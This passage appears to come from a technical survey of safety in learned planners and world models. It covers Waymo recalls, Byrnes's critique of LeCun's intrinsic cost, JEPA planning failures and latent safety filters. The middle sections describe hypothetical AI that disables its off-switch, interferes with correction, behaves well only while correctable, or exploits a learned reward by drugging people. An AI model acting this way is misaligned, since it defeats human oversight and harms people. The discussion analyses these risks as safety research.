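A December 2025 recall of Waymo's cars involved the order of two reasonable rules. The cars are supposed to stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and to avoid blocking "priority vehicles," which include school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars stopped for a bus, calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the lights were still flashing.

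The rule about blocking priority vehicles already existed, but it caused this behavior only after an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The priorities were already wrong, but the old predictions had not exposed the error. Designers who rank constraints don't have to choose weights, but they can still get the ranking wrong. Testing a ranking with one prediction method may not show how it will work with a later one.

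Waymo finished updating its fleet on November 17, 2025, eight weeks after the first known incident. On January 12, 2026, one of its cars passed a school bus that was picking up students in Austin, Texas, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). That November, NHTSA began to investigate whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the incidents, so they may not all come from the same error.

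Waymo had a similar problem in freeway construction zones. On May 18, 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones that marked closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software may have wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognize the construction zone. The update addressed both, and the cars began returning to freeways in late June.

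*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and issued another recall. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy in late November.

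Sometimes the safest quick fix is to leave the costs unchanged and limit where the machine operates. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. It slowed down but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo's interim remedy, which was to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

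The filings don't always explain Waymo's planner in enough detail to tell whether an error came from the costs or from perception. For example, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes a series of collisions with chains and gates either to how the software detected the objects or to how it responded. The recalls do show that a company with a large fleet and years of testing can still get priorities wrong in ordinary traffic, but they don't show that the cars are dangerous on average. Rivers notes that Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

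### The argument against LeCun's intrinsic cost

A robotaxi can do only a few things, mainly steer, brake and accelerate. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that mistakes in the cost would be much more dangerous in the highly capable AI that LeCun hopes to build. He was criticizing the intrinsic cost, the fixed part of the cost module in LeCun's 2022 paper.

LeCun suggests that this cost might include drives such as counterparts of pain, hunger and curiosity. Suppose a robot has a high cost when its battery is low, and its world model predicts that people might not recharge it. Plans that secure its power supply then have a lower predicted cost, even if they involve manipulating people or charging without permission. Byrnes makes the same point about curiosity, since people might not give the robot enough new things to explore.

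These are examples of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to gain resources, keep running and prevent changes to its goal. Removing hunger and pain from the cost would therefore not be enough. Byrnes argues that a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell would give an AI similar reasons, and that an AI may need curiosity to work at all.

A delivery robot shows when this step holds. The robot delivers four parcels an hour, its cost is the number of parcels left at the end of its planning horizon, and the staff switch it off at 5 p.m. Disabling the switch would take 15 minutes, as long as one delivery. If the planner looks ahead only to 5 p.m., the robot loses one delivery by disabling the switch and gains nothing. If the planner looks ahead to 8 p.m. and there are plenty of parcels, the robot still loses one delivery but can make 12 more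 after 5 p.m.

To do this, the robot needs a long horizon, a world model that includes the switch, and some action that can disable it. It doesn't need hunger or fear. The cart has none of the three requirements, and neither do most industrial controllers. Designers could also forbid the robot to touch the switch, but its next-best plan might be to spend the late afternoon where the switch-off signal doesn't reach, and they would have to anticipate that too. Instrumental convergence is therefore a serious concern for planners with many possible actions and long horizons, but it doesn't mean that every planner will seek control.

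LeCun's paper also suggests terms that would favor good behavior toward people, such as a low cost when the agent perceives joy in nearby humans. Nobody has a formula for joy, so engineers would probably have to train a network to recognize it. Byrnes sketches how this might work, but stresses that he is guessing what LeCun has in mind. People watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Is a human praising me right now?" A network learns to predict a combined score, and the engineers then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

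The questions themselves may be wrong. Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin drips, so that they deliriously thank it again and again. The AI has company, the people seem joyful, and nobody is in pain, so the network could predict the ratings correctly and still give this scene an excellent score.

Even with good questions, Byrnes sees two separate problems of generalization, meaning how well a trained network works on cases unlike its training data:

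- **The score.** The network learned from labeled video, but it will have to rate scenes unlike any that people labeled. An AI might discover that films with certain odd textures get a better score than any real group of happy people.
- **The critic.** This network learned to predict future intrinsic cost from the AI's past experience, but it will have to rate plans unlike anything the AI has done. It may give a strange plan a low predicted cost even if the intrinsic cost would turn out to be high.

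Designers can avoid the first problem wherever they can use a formula instead of a learned score. They can do this for a minimum distance between a robot's arm and a person, although the robot still has to detect the person. They can avoid the second problem by having the planner simulate a whole plan and apply the fixed cost to every predicted state. A terminal set with a proven controller can then cover what happens after the plan ends.

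Both remedies work best for short, well-understood tasks. A planner can't simulate every step of a project that lasts months, so it would probably need a critic or something similar. Learned estimates of the future can fail even in short tasks. The estimate used in the seven-joint robot arm's terminal constraint may have failed in this way.

### How a search finds mistakes

Byrnes calls both problems adversarial because the planner searches for low-cost plans, and a plan that the network wrongly rates as good also has a low cost.

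A more powerful search makes a learned guardrail less reliable. Suppose the guardrail catches 99.9 percent of harmful plans, and the harmful plans do the task better than any safe one. If the planner considers one harmful plan, the guardrail has a 0.1 percent chance of missing it. If the planner considers 1,000, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. With 5,000, it is over 99 percent. If any get through, the planner chooses one of them, because they have a lower cost than any safe plan.

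LeCun uses this formula against LLMs, and its weakness in both cases is that it assumes errors are independent. A network tends to evaluate similar plans similarly, so 1,000 versions of one shortcut may amount to only a few independent attempts.

On the other hand, LeCun's planner can follow the slope of the cost instead of picking plans at random. Researchers use much the same method to construct *adversarial examples*, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network misjudges them. The planner has less freedom than those researchers, who can change any pixel, because it can reach only states that its world model predicts some action will produce. Errors in a learned world model would widen that range.

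An obvious defense is to penalize plans that differ too much from the training data. Byrnes thinks the idea may have merit, but that the simplest versions would prevent an AI from learning new things or doing research. That limitation would matter little for a warehouse robot.

### Replies to the argument

LeCun's main answer is to hard-wire the guardrails. If that works, neither further training nor the AI itself can weaken the cost. But hard-wiring also preserves any initial mistake.

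LeCun treats the choice of guardrails as a separate problem and admits it is not yet solved. Byrnes's concern about the learned score applies to any guardrail that engineers train.

A learned guardrail may also be hard to keep fixed. One reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that the cost module probably receives the latent state instead of raw video. Byrnes replied that the latent state changes as the world model learns. Suppose a frozen guardrail uses the seventeenth number in the latent state as the distance to the nearest person. If further training changes what that number represents, the guardrail stops protecting people even though its code hasn't changed. Engineers could freeze the network that computes the latent state, but then the AI could not learn new ways to represent the world. Retraining the guardrail instead would mean it was no longer immutable.

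LeCun also expects developers to have time to correct mistakes. According to dig.watch, he said in the July 2025 interview that human-level AI would not arrive as a single event, and that developers would first build systems as intelligent as a rat or a cat. He makes a similar point in his comparison with aircraft.

Waymo's record gives this reply some support. The company fixed the pole problem in about two weeks. The trouble with school buses and closed lanes lasted longer, but the company reported no injuries from the closed-lane incidents. Correction was possible because people noticed the failures, the damage was limited, Waymo could update or withdraw every car, and the cars could not interfere with an update. A more capable planner might be able to interfere, and instrumental convergence would give it a reason to do so. It might also behave well while people could still correct it,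 if its world model predicted that bad behavior would lead to a correction. Rat-level systems could not make such plans, so experience with them might reveal little about this risk.

LeCun's two replies are in tension. The 2022 paper rules out "external modifications" to the intrinsic cost, but repeated correction requires them. Another of Byrnes's readers sensibly suggests reconciling the two replies by keeping the cost fixed while the AI operates and letting people revise it carefully between versions.

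The same reader argues that it might be possible to align a modified version of LeCun's architecture with human values. An added module, the "altruism controller," would track how much of a plan's appeal comes from its benefits to people and how much from instrumental gains such as power and resources. If the share from instrumental gains were unusually high, the AI would have to plan again. The reader concedes that the module could fail or the AI could tamper with it.

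This could catch the delivery robot that disables its switch, if the module recognized the plan's purpose. It would probably miss the heroin plan, since the learned score rates that plan as very good for people. The reader also suggests training modules to check plans against ethics, science and other disciplines, but Byrnes answers that he has no idea what code would do that.

Byrnes thinks the architecture could lead to safe AI if somebody worked out what to put in the intrinsic cost, and he takes human kindness as some evidence that a solution exists. He objects to building the rest of the system before solving that problem. He also thinks that separating the world model from the critic gives engineers more ways to intervene, because they know where each one is and what it is for. A reader objected that the labels can be misleading, since the critic and the actor may each contain a partial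 world model.

Byrnes's argument refutes the idea that the architecture alone makes an AI safe, and LeCun admits as much when he discusses the guardrails. The argument is less convincing as a forecast, because it depends on guesses about a cost module that nobody has specified in detail. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, plans industrial uses in which engineers can often write the limits as formulas and restrict the available actions, so most of the argument would not apply there.

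### Asking a language model for the constraints

Engineers can't list every hazard in a kitchen, but a language model has learned about many of them from text. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024), Brunke, Zhang and colleagues used this knowledge to constrain a robot arm. Their program builds a 3D map of the scene with each object labeled. The language model then infers what would be unsafe, such as moving a cup of water above a laptop or tilting the cup. The program turns these inferences into CBF conditions, adds the usual conditions for avoiding collisions, and uses them all to filter the arm's commands. The researchers demonstrated the filter in a real kitchen, on commands from a person operating the arm remotely and from trained policies.

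For the cup and the laptop, the barrier could be the horizontal distance from the cup to the column of space above the laptop. If the arm can follow speed commands almost instantly, this is a valid CBF for a stationary laptop, and the filter can keep the cup out of the column. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the map and the list. If the vision system labels the laptop as a tray, the LLM may not list it as something to keep water away from, much as Waymo's software gave little weight to avoiding the pole.

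Small error rates matter because the LLM must judge so many combinations. With 20 objects in the room and three kinds of spatial relationship, it makes 60 judgments about whatever the arm is holding. If each is right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all 60 are right only 55 percent of the time. Some mistakes would forbid harmless movements, and others would leave a hazard off the list.

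Engineers could ask the LLM three times and keep every hazard it mentions at least once. If it misses a hazard 5 percent of the time and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time, three independent answers would reduce misses to about 0.01 percent but raise false alarms to 14 percent. The actual reduction in misses would be smaller, because a model that misses a hazard once is likely to miss it again.

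This approach has an important advantage over a learned score inside the planner. The LLM sets the constraints before the filter uses them, so people can read and correct them. The planner also can't search for movements that fool the LLM, because the regions of space and the tilt limits are already fixed. It could still find gaps between the rules. For example, if the list forbids holding the cup above the laptop but doesn't mention tilting, the arm could stop beside the laptop and pour.

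A complete list of rules also doesn't settle which rule should take priority. Waymo already had a rule to stay stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, which an LLM would surely include in its list. Waymo's cars drove on because another rule took priority and a new prediction method brought the two into conflict.

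## What goes wrong when the world model is learned?

A planner can check its rules only against the states it predicts, even if it has the right rules in the right order. The cart's predictions came from a formula whose error engineers could measure and bound. LeCun's planners would instead learn to predict from video. Researchers have built enough small planners of this kind to show how their predictions fail.

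### Training and planning in latent space

LeCun's preferred design for a world model is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA). An *encoder* network turns each camera image into a latent state z. A *predictor* network estimates the next latent state from the current one and an action. Because the predictor doesn't have to generate the next image, it can ignore details such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

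Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a small JEPA that trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. Its latent state has 192 numbers. It learns from recordings of images and actions by minimizing

(distance between predicted and actual next z)² + λR

where the actual next z is the encoder's output for the next image and λ is a weight. Without R, the encoder could make the first term zero by giving every image the same latent state, which would be useless for planning. This failure is called *collapse*. The term R prevents it by measuring the latent states along 1,024 random directions and penalizing any departure from a bell curve.

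Another way to prevent collapse is to freeze a trained encoder and train only the predictor. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) did this with an encoder trained on photographs. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then froze it and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings.

A person gives such a system a task by supplying an image of the goal. The planner looks for actions whose last predicted latent state is closest to that of the goal image. It usually searches with the *cross-entropy method* (CEM). On a task called Push-T, in which a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, LeWorldModel's planner draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and draws the next 300 around them. After 30 rounds, it returns the average of the best sequences.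 A *gradient-based planner* instead improves a single sequence in small steps, as LeCun's actor module would. This takes much less computation than CEM.

LeWorldModel solved 96 percent of Push-T problems when planning with CEM. DINO-WM scored between 90 and 98 percent on four simulated tasks. V-JEPA 2 controlled real robot arms in two labs that were not in its training data. When people supplied images of the intermediate steps, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of trials, and a box in 65 percent. A policy trained to imitate recorded movements succeeded in 15 percent of trials with the cup and 10 percent with the box. But V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each action, which is a long time if a person is moving nearby.

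These are good results for planning, but they provide little evidence about guardrails. In all three systems, the planning cost measures only the distance to the goal, so the trials show how often the robot finished its task, not whether it would have satisfied a constraint along the way.

### No error bound away from the data

Robust CBFs and tube MPC need a worst-case limit on the model's error, but training gives only the average error on familiar data. For a JEPA, even that average is hard to interpret, because an error of 0.3 in latent space doesn't correspond to a fixed distance in centimeters.

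Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, divided the Push-T workspace into 64 squares and counted how often the block appeared in each square in LeWorldModel's training data. The released model solved every problem that began in the well-covered middle but only 80 percent of those that began in sparsely covered areas, mostly near the edges. They also trained a separate network to convert the model's latent states into physical units, and found that the model predicted the block's position less accurately in the sparsely covered areas.

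Larger changes do more damage. Zhou and colleagues trained DINO-WM on four block shapes and tested it on new ones, where it succeeded 34 percent of the time. *Flow-JEPA* (2026) reports that changes in appearance irrelevant to the task can substantially degrade planning, even when the objects move exactly as before. Better encoders help but don't solve the problem. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026), a planner with a newer V-JEPA encoder completed 83 of 180 episodes with corrupted or partly hidden images, while planners with two other kinds of encoder completed 1 and 12. The V-JEPA planner had been almost perfect on clean images.

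A good benchmark score can hide these weaknesses. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *stable-worldmodel* that training data may lack examples of some kinds of contact, or of changed friction or mass. Their software lets researchers vary such properties in simulation and see whether the planner still works. These tests can reveal failures, but they can't bound the error in untested conditions.

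To deal with the problem, Assran and colleagues limited each planned movement to about 13 centimeters, because larger movements were unlike most of the training data. They also tried different camera positions by hand until one worked well. Any engineer could enforce the movement limit as a hard constraint, but the camera position is harder to maintain because someone could bump the camera.

### Details missing from the latent state

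A JEPA learns to keep whatever helps it predict the next latent state. Training does little to preserve details that are hard to predict or seldom affect anything else, and a small child at the edge of the picture might be such a detail. The term R makes the latent states vary, but it doesn't determine what the variation represents.

Researchers test for missing details by training a small network, called a *probe*, to estimate physical quantities from the latent states. Maes and colleagues did this for a simulated robot arm that moves a cube. The table shows the correlation between the probe's estimates and the true values, where 1 is perfect.

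| Quantity | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Gripper position | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gripper rotation | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Joint speeds | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Cube rotation | 0.16 | 0.30 |

DINO-WM's score for gripper rotation shows that the images contained this information. LeWorldModel apparently lost most of it, although its low score could also mean that the probe was too simple to find the information. A system that tracked the gripper's position but not its rotation could not reliably apply LeCun's guardrail about kitchen knives, because it would not represent where the blade was pointing.

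The cart shows why no guardrail can make up for the loss. If it can brake at 5 meters per second squared and is 2 meters from the wall, it can stop from 4 meters per second but not from 5. If the encoder gives both situations the same latent state, any barrier computed from that state has the same value for both, so it either lets the fast cart crash or stops the slow one unnecessarily.

Engineers can supply some of the missing information. A single image can't show speed, so LeWorldModel's predictor receives the last three images on the cube task. V-JEPA 2's predictor receives the gripper's measured position and rotation in addition to images. This works well when engineers know which quantities they will need.

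Making a world model keep more detail overall can lower its success rate or slow its planning. When Maes and colleagues also trained LeWorldModel to reconstruct its input images, its success rate on Push-T fell from 96 to 86 percent. DINO-WM, which keeps a separate list of numbers for each image patch, succeeded on the same task 90 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent when Zhou and colleagues used a single list for the whole image. But LeWorldModel, which uses a single list, plans up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM.

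### Long predictions drift

Errors build up over any long prediction, and engineers usually don't know a learned model's largest one-step error or how fast the dynamics amplify it. Assran and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2's predictions became less accurate over longer sequences. In their timed comparison with another model, V-JEPA 2's planner looked only one step ahead, and people supplied the intermediate goals for longer tasks.

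Some long-range failures have causes other than drift. In a reproduction of LeWorldModel described in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a simulated agent reached 94 percent of goals 25 steps away but only 26 percent of goals 100 steps away. Of three saved versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions did best on the distant goals. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly. A planner that looked five steps ahead still failed when the target was twenty steps away.

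The cost function causes the failures in these cases. To get around a wall, an agent must first move away from its goal, but a planner that measures only the distance to the goal at the end of a short plan will reject that move. A better cost function could fix this without a better model. For safety, drift in the model's predictions is harder to avoid, because a guardrail applies to every predicted state and the proof of recursive feasibility depends on the last one.

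### Plans that win because the model is wrong

A search can exploit mistakes in a learned world model just as it can in a learned cost. Suppose many plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each plan's cost has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. On average, the model will underestimate the cost of the best-looking of 100 plans by about 2.5σ, and of the best-looking of 10,000 by about 3.9σ. LeWorldModel's planner evaluates 9,000 sequences for each plan on Push-T, although these are not independent because each round builds on the last.

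The effect grows slowly with the number of plans when every estimate is equally reliable, but it is much stronger when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose that 9,900 of the 10,000 plans resemble the training data and have a typical error of 1, while the other 100 are strange and have a typical error of 3. The model will underestimate the cost of the best-looking familiar plan by about 3.9 and that of the best-looking strange plan by about 7.5, so the planner will almost always choose a strange plan.

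The same problem weakens safety margins. If the error in the predicted distance to a person has a standard deviation of 1 centimeter, a margin of 3 centimeters is enough for about 99.9 percent of random plans. But out of 10,000 plans that would touch the person, about 13 would have a predicted gap of at least 3 centimeters. If passing close to the person saves time, the planner may well choose one of those 13.

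In practice, plans differ in true cost, which weakens the effect. If the true costs have standard deviation τ, then on average a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of any difference in predicted cost is real. Early in a search the candidates differ widely, and if τ = 3σ, for example, 90 percent of the difference is real. As the search narrows to similar plans, τ shrinks, and when it equals σ, half of the difference is error.

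Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how much of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true cost. They tested DINO-WM on a task called Wall, in which an agent must go through a door to reach a goal in another room. 85 percent of the difference carried over after 10 rounds of CEM, but only 44 percent after 20.

When the planner's current plan was run in the simulator after every round, on 148 problems, the success rate rose to 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout. By round 30, the current plan failed on 52 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In one example, the model predicted that the agent would reach its goal, but in the simulator the agent ended up on the wrong side of a wall.

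In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and sampling planner, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent of such problems.

The model's predictions did not reveal which plans would fail. Tian and colleagues scored several warning signs by how well they separated good plans from bad ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On the Wall task, the predicted cost scored 0.51. A measure of how unusual the predicted final state looked did no better, because the search had already selected plans that the model predicted would end in an ordinary state near the goal.

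The failures in Wall came from a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions show it moving one, and the model learned both. Correcting the positions raised success to 82 percent and cut the share of lost problems to 5 percent. Since this mistake caused the most dramatic result, a clean dataset might show much less exploitation. But the model's error on test data had looked normal, even though the search found plans that depended on the mistake.

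Gradient-based planners may be more vulnerable. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found that as a gradient-based planner worked in a simulated maze, the distance to the goal predicted by DINO-WM shrank but the true distance did not. They suggest that the planner can gradually move into states unlike the training data, and that training on next-state prediction does nothing to make the gradients it follows reliable.

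With CEM, they found almost no gap between predicted and true distances. Tian and colleagues also found that, with DINO-WM, CEM lost none of the problems it had solved in a maze of this kind, but half of those it had solved on Wall. CEM's apparent resistance to model errors therefore seems to depend on the task.

### Remedies

Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, note that a cost based only on the goal gives a planner no reason to stay near the actions and states in its training data. Several remedies try to supply one. A *disagreement penalty* uses several predictors, which tend to give similar answers near the training data and different ones elsewhere. The planner minimizes

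predicted cost + β × (disagreement among the predictors)

where β is a weight. Tian and colleagues compared this with other remedies on Wall, where the planner had to succeed with a single plan.

| Remedy | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Limit actions to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search after the best round | 56% |
| Penalize disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
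| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Correct the training data | 82% |

The paper's own method, the *round-trip check*, uses a small network to estimate, from two successive predicted states, the total of the actions between them. The planner penalizes a plan if this estimate differs from the plan's actions. The check adds at most about 3 percent to the planning time. But it did not significantly improve planners that rarely lost problems, and in one such case success fell from 67 to 52 percent.

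Checking for disagreement can miss errors, because predictors trained on the same faulty recordings can all make the same wrong prediction. A low enough predicted cost can also outweigh the penalty for disagreement, while a strict limit on disagreement would keep the robot from doing anything new.

Agrawal and colleagues changed the model instead of the planner. In *adversarial training*, they found the small change to each latent state and action that most increased the prediction error, then trained the model to predict the original outcome despite that change. They also tried a more obvious remedy, *online training*, in which they ran the planner's plans in a simulator and trained the model on the outcomes. The table gives success rates with replanning.

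| Task | Gradient-based, original model | After online training | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

Adversarial training did far better, apparently because it made the cost vary more smoothly with the actions. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther et al., 2026) also reports that adversarial training of the encoder made four families of world model more robust to deliberate attacks. But the training covers only small changes around the recorded data. It also doesn't teach the model what a changed action would do, because the target is still the outcome of the original action.

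Other methods use what the robot observes as it works. *AdaJEPA* (2026) describes a model that updates a small part of itself during operation, which nearly doubled planning success on unfamiliar block shapes. But each update, like any retraining, may invalidate earlier test results or error bounds. A controller could also compare each prediction with the next image and switch to a fallback when they differ too much. LeWorldModel's prediction error rose sharply when Maes and colleagues made objects jump to random places. This check detects a problem only after a prediction has failed, so it helps only if the robot can still stop safely.

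Replanning also hides many failures. On Wall, CEM succeeded on 88 percent of problems when it could make a second plan and stopped each search after 10 rounds. A second plan is much less useful to an agent that has hit a person than to one that has missed a door.

### Why accurate predictions are not enough

Developers often choose between versions of a world model by their one-step prediction error. Cheung and He tested whether this error predicts planning success by training LeWorldModel further and saving a copy after each pass through the data. On Push-T, the first pass cut the error by 32 percent and raised success from 90 to 94 percent. Over the next four passes, the error kept falling but success didn't improve. Across the fifteen saved copies from three training runs, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. In a navigation task, a 93 percent reduction in error changed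 success by less than one percentage point.

The success rates are noisy, so the study could have missed small gains. But success also stopped improving in the sparsely covered areas, where the planner still failed more than a tenth of the time and so had room to improve. A model's average error can fall a lot without reducing the rare errors that a search exploits.

Prediction accuracy is an even weaker guide to safety. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) distinguishes prediction from *assurance*, which means using evidence and analysis to build justified confidence that a system will remain acceptably safe where people intend to use it. A model might learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but engineers also need to know how the system's safety would change if visibility got worse or a sensor became less reliable, and whether the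 conditions they tested still hold.

Zou notes that operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints often remain outside the world model. Keeping the constraints separate is an advantage of LeCun's design, but leaving out the assumptions and uncertainty bounds is a gap. Before engineers can use a learned model in a safety argument, they need a bound on its error for the plans the search selects, and a way to tell when that bound no longer holds.

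## Can guarantees be rebuilt for a learned world model?

A robot that lifts an open bag of candy by the wrong end will spill it, but nobody has a formula for this hazard. Writing one would require equations for the soft bag, the loose candy and their contact with the gripper. Since 2025, researchers have built filters that learn such hazards from images. The early ones worked fairly well but had no proofs. Newer methods have theorems, but these rest on assumptions that a planner can break just by searching for good plans.

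### Learning which states lead to failure

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced the *latent safety filter*. The method trains a world model on recordings of a robot, including its failures. People label the recorded images as safe or failed, and a small network learns from the labels to give each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), positive for safe states and negative for failures.

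The margin detects a spill only once it has happened. To detect when a spill has become unavoidable, the filter uses the value function V from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible. The latent state is too large to compute V on a grid, so the researchers train a network to approximate it by trial and error inside the world model. They also train a fallback policy to keep V high. At each step, the filter predicts the result of the proposed action, and the fallback policy takes over if V would fall below a threshold.

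In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. In a recording of one failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the margin turned negative only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share in which a red block was knocked over from 36 to 20 percent. The researchers also tested a simulated car for which they could calculate the true safe set. Using only images and the car's heading, the fallback policy avoided a crash from 240 of 250 states where an exact controller could avoid one.

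Nakamura and colleagues note that even if V were solved perfectly, the assurance would hold only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. When they trained the car's world model on recordings without right turns, the filter treated failure as unavoidable in states where only a right turn could prevent it. That mistake made the filter too cautious, whereas training the model only on dry roads would make the filter too permissive on wet ones.

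### Why a classifier makes a poor barrier

A filter that hands over control completely can prevent the robot from doing its job. A control barrier function (CBF) filter changes an action only as much as necessary, but it needs a function that falls gradually as the robot nears danger. A classifier's output is nearly flat on both sides of a sudden jump, which makes it poorly suited to this use.

Suppose the cart's margin is +1 whenever it is clear of the wall and −1 when it hits. V is then +1 in every state from which the cart can still stop, so coasting and braking get the same score at 10 meters. If the margin is instead the distance to the wall, V is the distance the cart would have left if it braked fully. Coasting toward the wall reduces V and full braking doesn't, so the filter can compare the two actions long before the cart has to brake.

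Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, prove a limit on how steep V can be. Let K(ℓ) and K(V) be the steepest slopes of the margin and the value function, and let L again be the most that one step of the dynamics can stretch a gap between two states. The training also uses a discount factor ρ, a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. If ρL is less than 1, then

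K(V) ≤ K(ℓ) × the larger of 1 and (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρL)

When L is at most 1, V is never steeper than the margin. With ρ = 0.9 and L = 1.1, V can be up to ten times as steep, and with L = 1.2 the theorem no longer applies. Because the theorem only gives an upper limit on V's steepness, it shows that a smooth margin can ensure a smooth V, but not that a steep margin always ruins V. The experiments suggest that it often does.

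The paper's method, LatentCBF, adds a *gradient penalty* to the classifier's training, which pushes the slope between safe and failed examples toward a chosen value and needs no extra labels. LatentCBF also trains V on actions from both the robot's ordinary policy and the fallback policy, because the filter will have to evaluate the ordinary policy's actions. Without this second change, the robot spilled candy in 20 percent of trials in one hardware test.

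In the main hardware test, a trained policy tried to pick up the bag 20 times from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to the fallback policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| CBF without the gradient penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, so the rise from 38 to 80 percent came from finishing the task more often. Zero spills in 60 trials is consistent with a true spill rate of up to about 5 percent. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues say they cannot give a formal guarantee because their method relies on learned components.

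### Checking a learned barrier

A smooth function isn't necessarily a valid control barrier function (CBF). *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) describes a network trained to act as a barrier for a simulated robot arm, with every plan checked in a separate geometric simulator. With one fixed obstacle, 75.6 percent of plans made using the barrier reached the target without a collision, compared with 63.6 percent for the best of 35 versions of a collision classifier. With four possible obstacle positions, the barrier's success rate was 83.8 percent.

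With obstacles of random size and position it fell to 33.0 percent, far below the 70.5 percent that an older classifier-based planner achieved under matching conditions. Ravula and Ramesh partly blame *covariate shift*, a difference between the inputs a network receives in training and in use. They had trained the barrier on the movements of a planner that ignored obstacles, but in use the barrier often received states that were already unsafe. A CBF can keep a system inside its safe set, but it isn't designed to bring back one that is far outside.

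Even with the fixed obstacle, 18 percent of the plans collided. In Kim's terms, the network was only a candidate CBF, because nobody had shown that it met the condition at every state.

For some networks, a computer can prove this. Ravula and Ramesh cite work on exact verification of barriers built from *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network consists of flat pieces, so the computer can check one piece at a time. Here is a barrier for the cart with two ReLU units:

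h = p − 0.4·max(0, v) − 0.4·max(0, v − 2)

Under full braking at 5 meters per second squared, dh/dt is 2 − v at speeds between 0 and 2, and 4 − v between 2 and 4. Neither expression is negative in its range, and a cart standing still or rolling away is also safe. These two checks therefore prove that h is valid at every speed up to 4 meters per second. At that speed h is slightly conservative, since it requires 2.4 meters of room instead of the 1.6 meters needed to stop. If training had produced 0.3 as the first weight, the check would have failed at speeds just below 2.

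FOSSIL, a software tool from 2021, automates this process. It trains a network, searches for a state that breaks the condition, adds that state to the training data and repeats until the search proves that no such state exists. This is difficult for large networks because the number of flat pieces can grow very quickly with the number of units. Ravula and Ramesh's barrier has 8,192 hidden units of a curved type that doesn't produce flat pieces.

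A verifier also needs equations for the dynamics. In a latent space it has only the learned predictor, so its proof applies only to the world model. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes two margins that would extend such a proof to the real system. The first covers the predictor's error, and the second covers differences in safety between real states that share a latent state. Calculating either margin requires the true state, which a robot working from images doesn't have.

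### Calibrating the model's error

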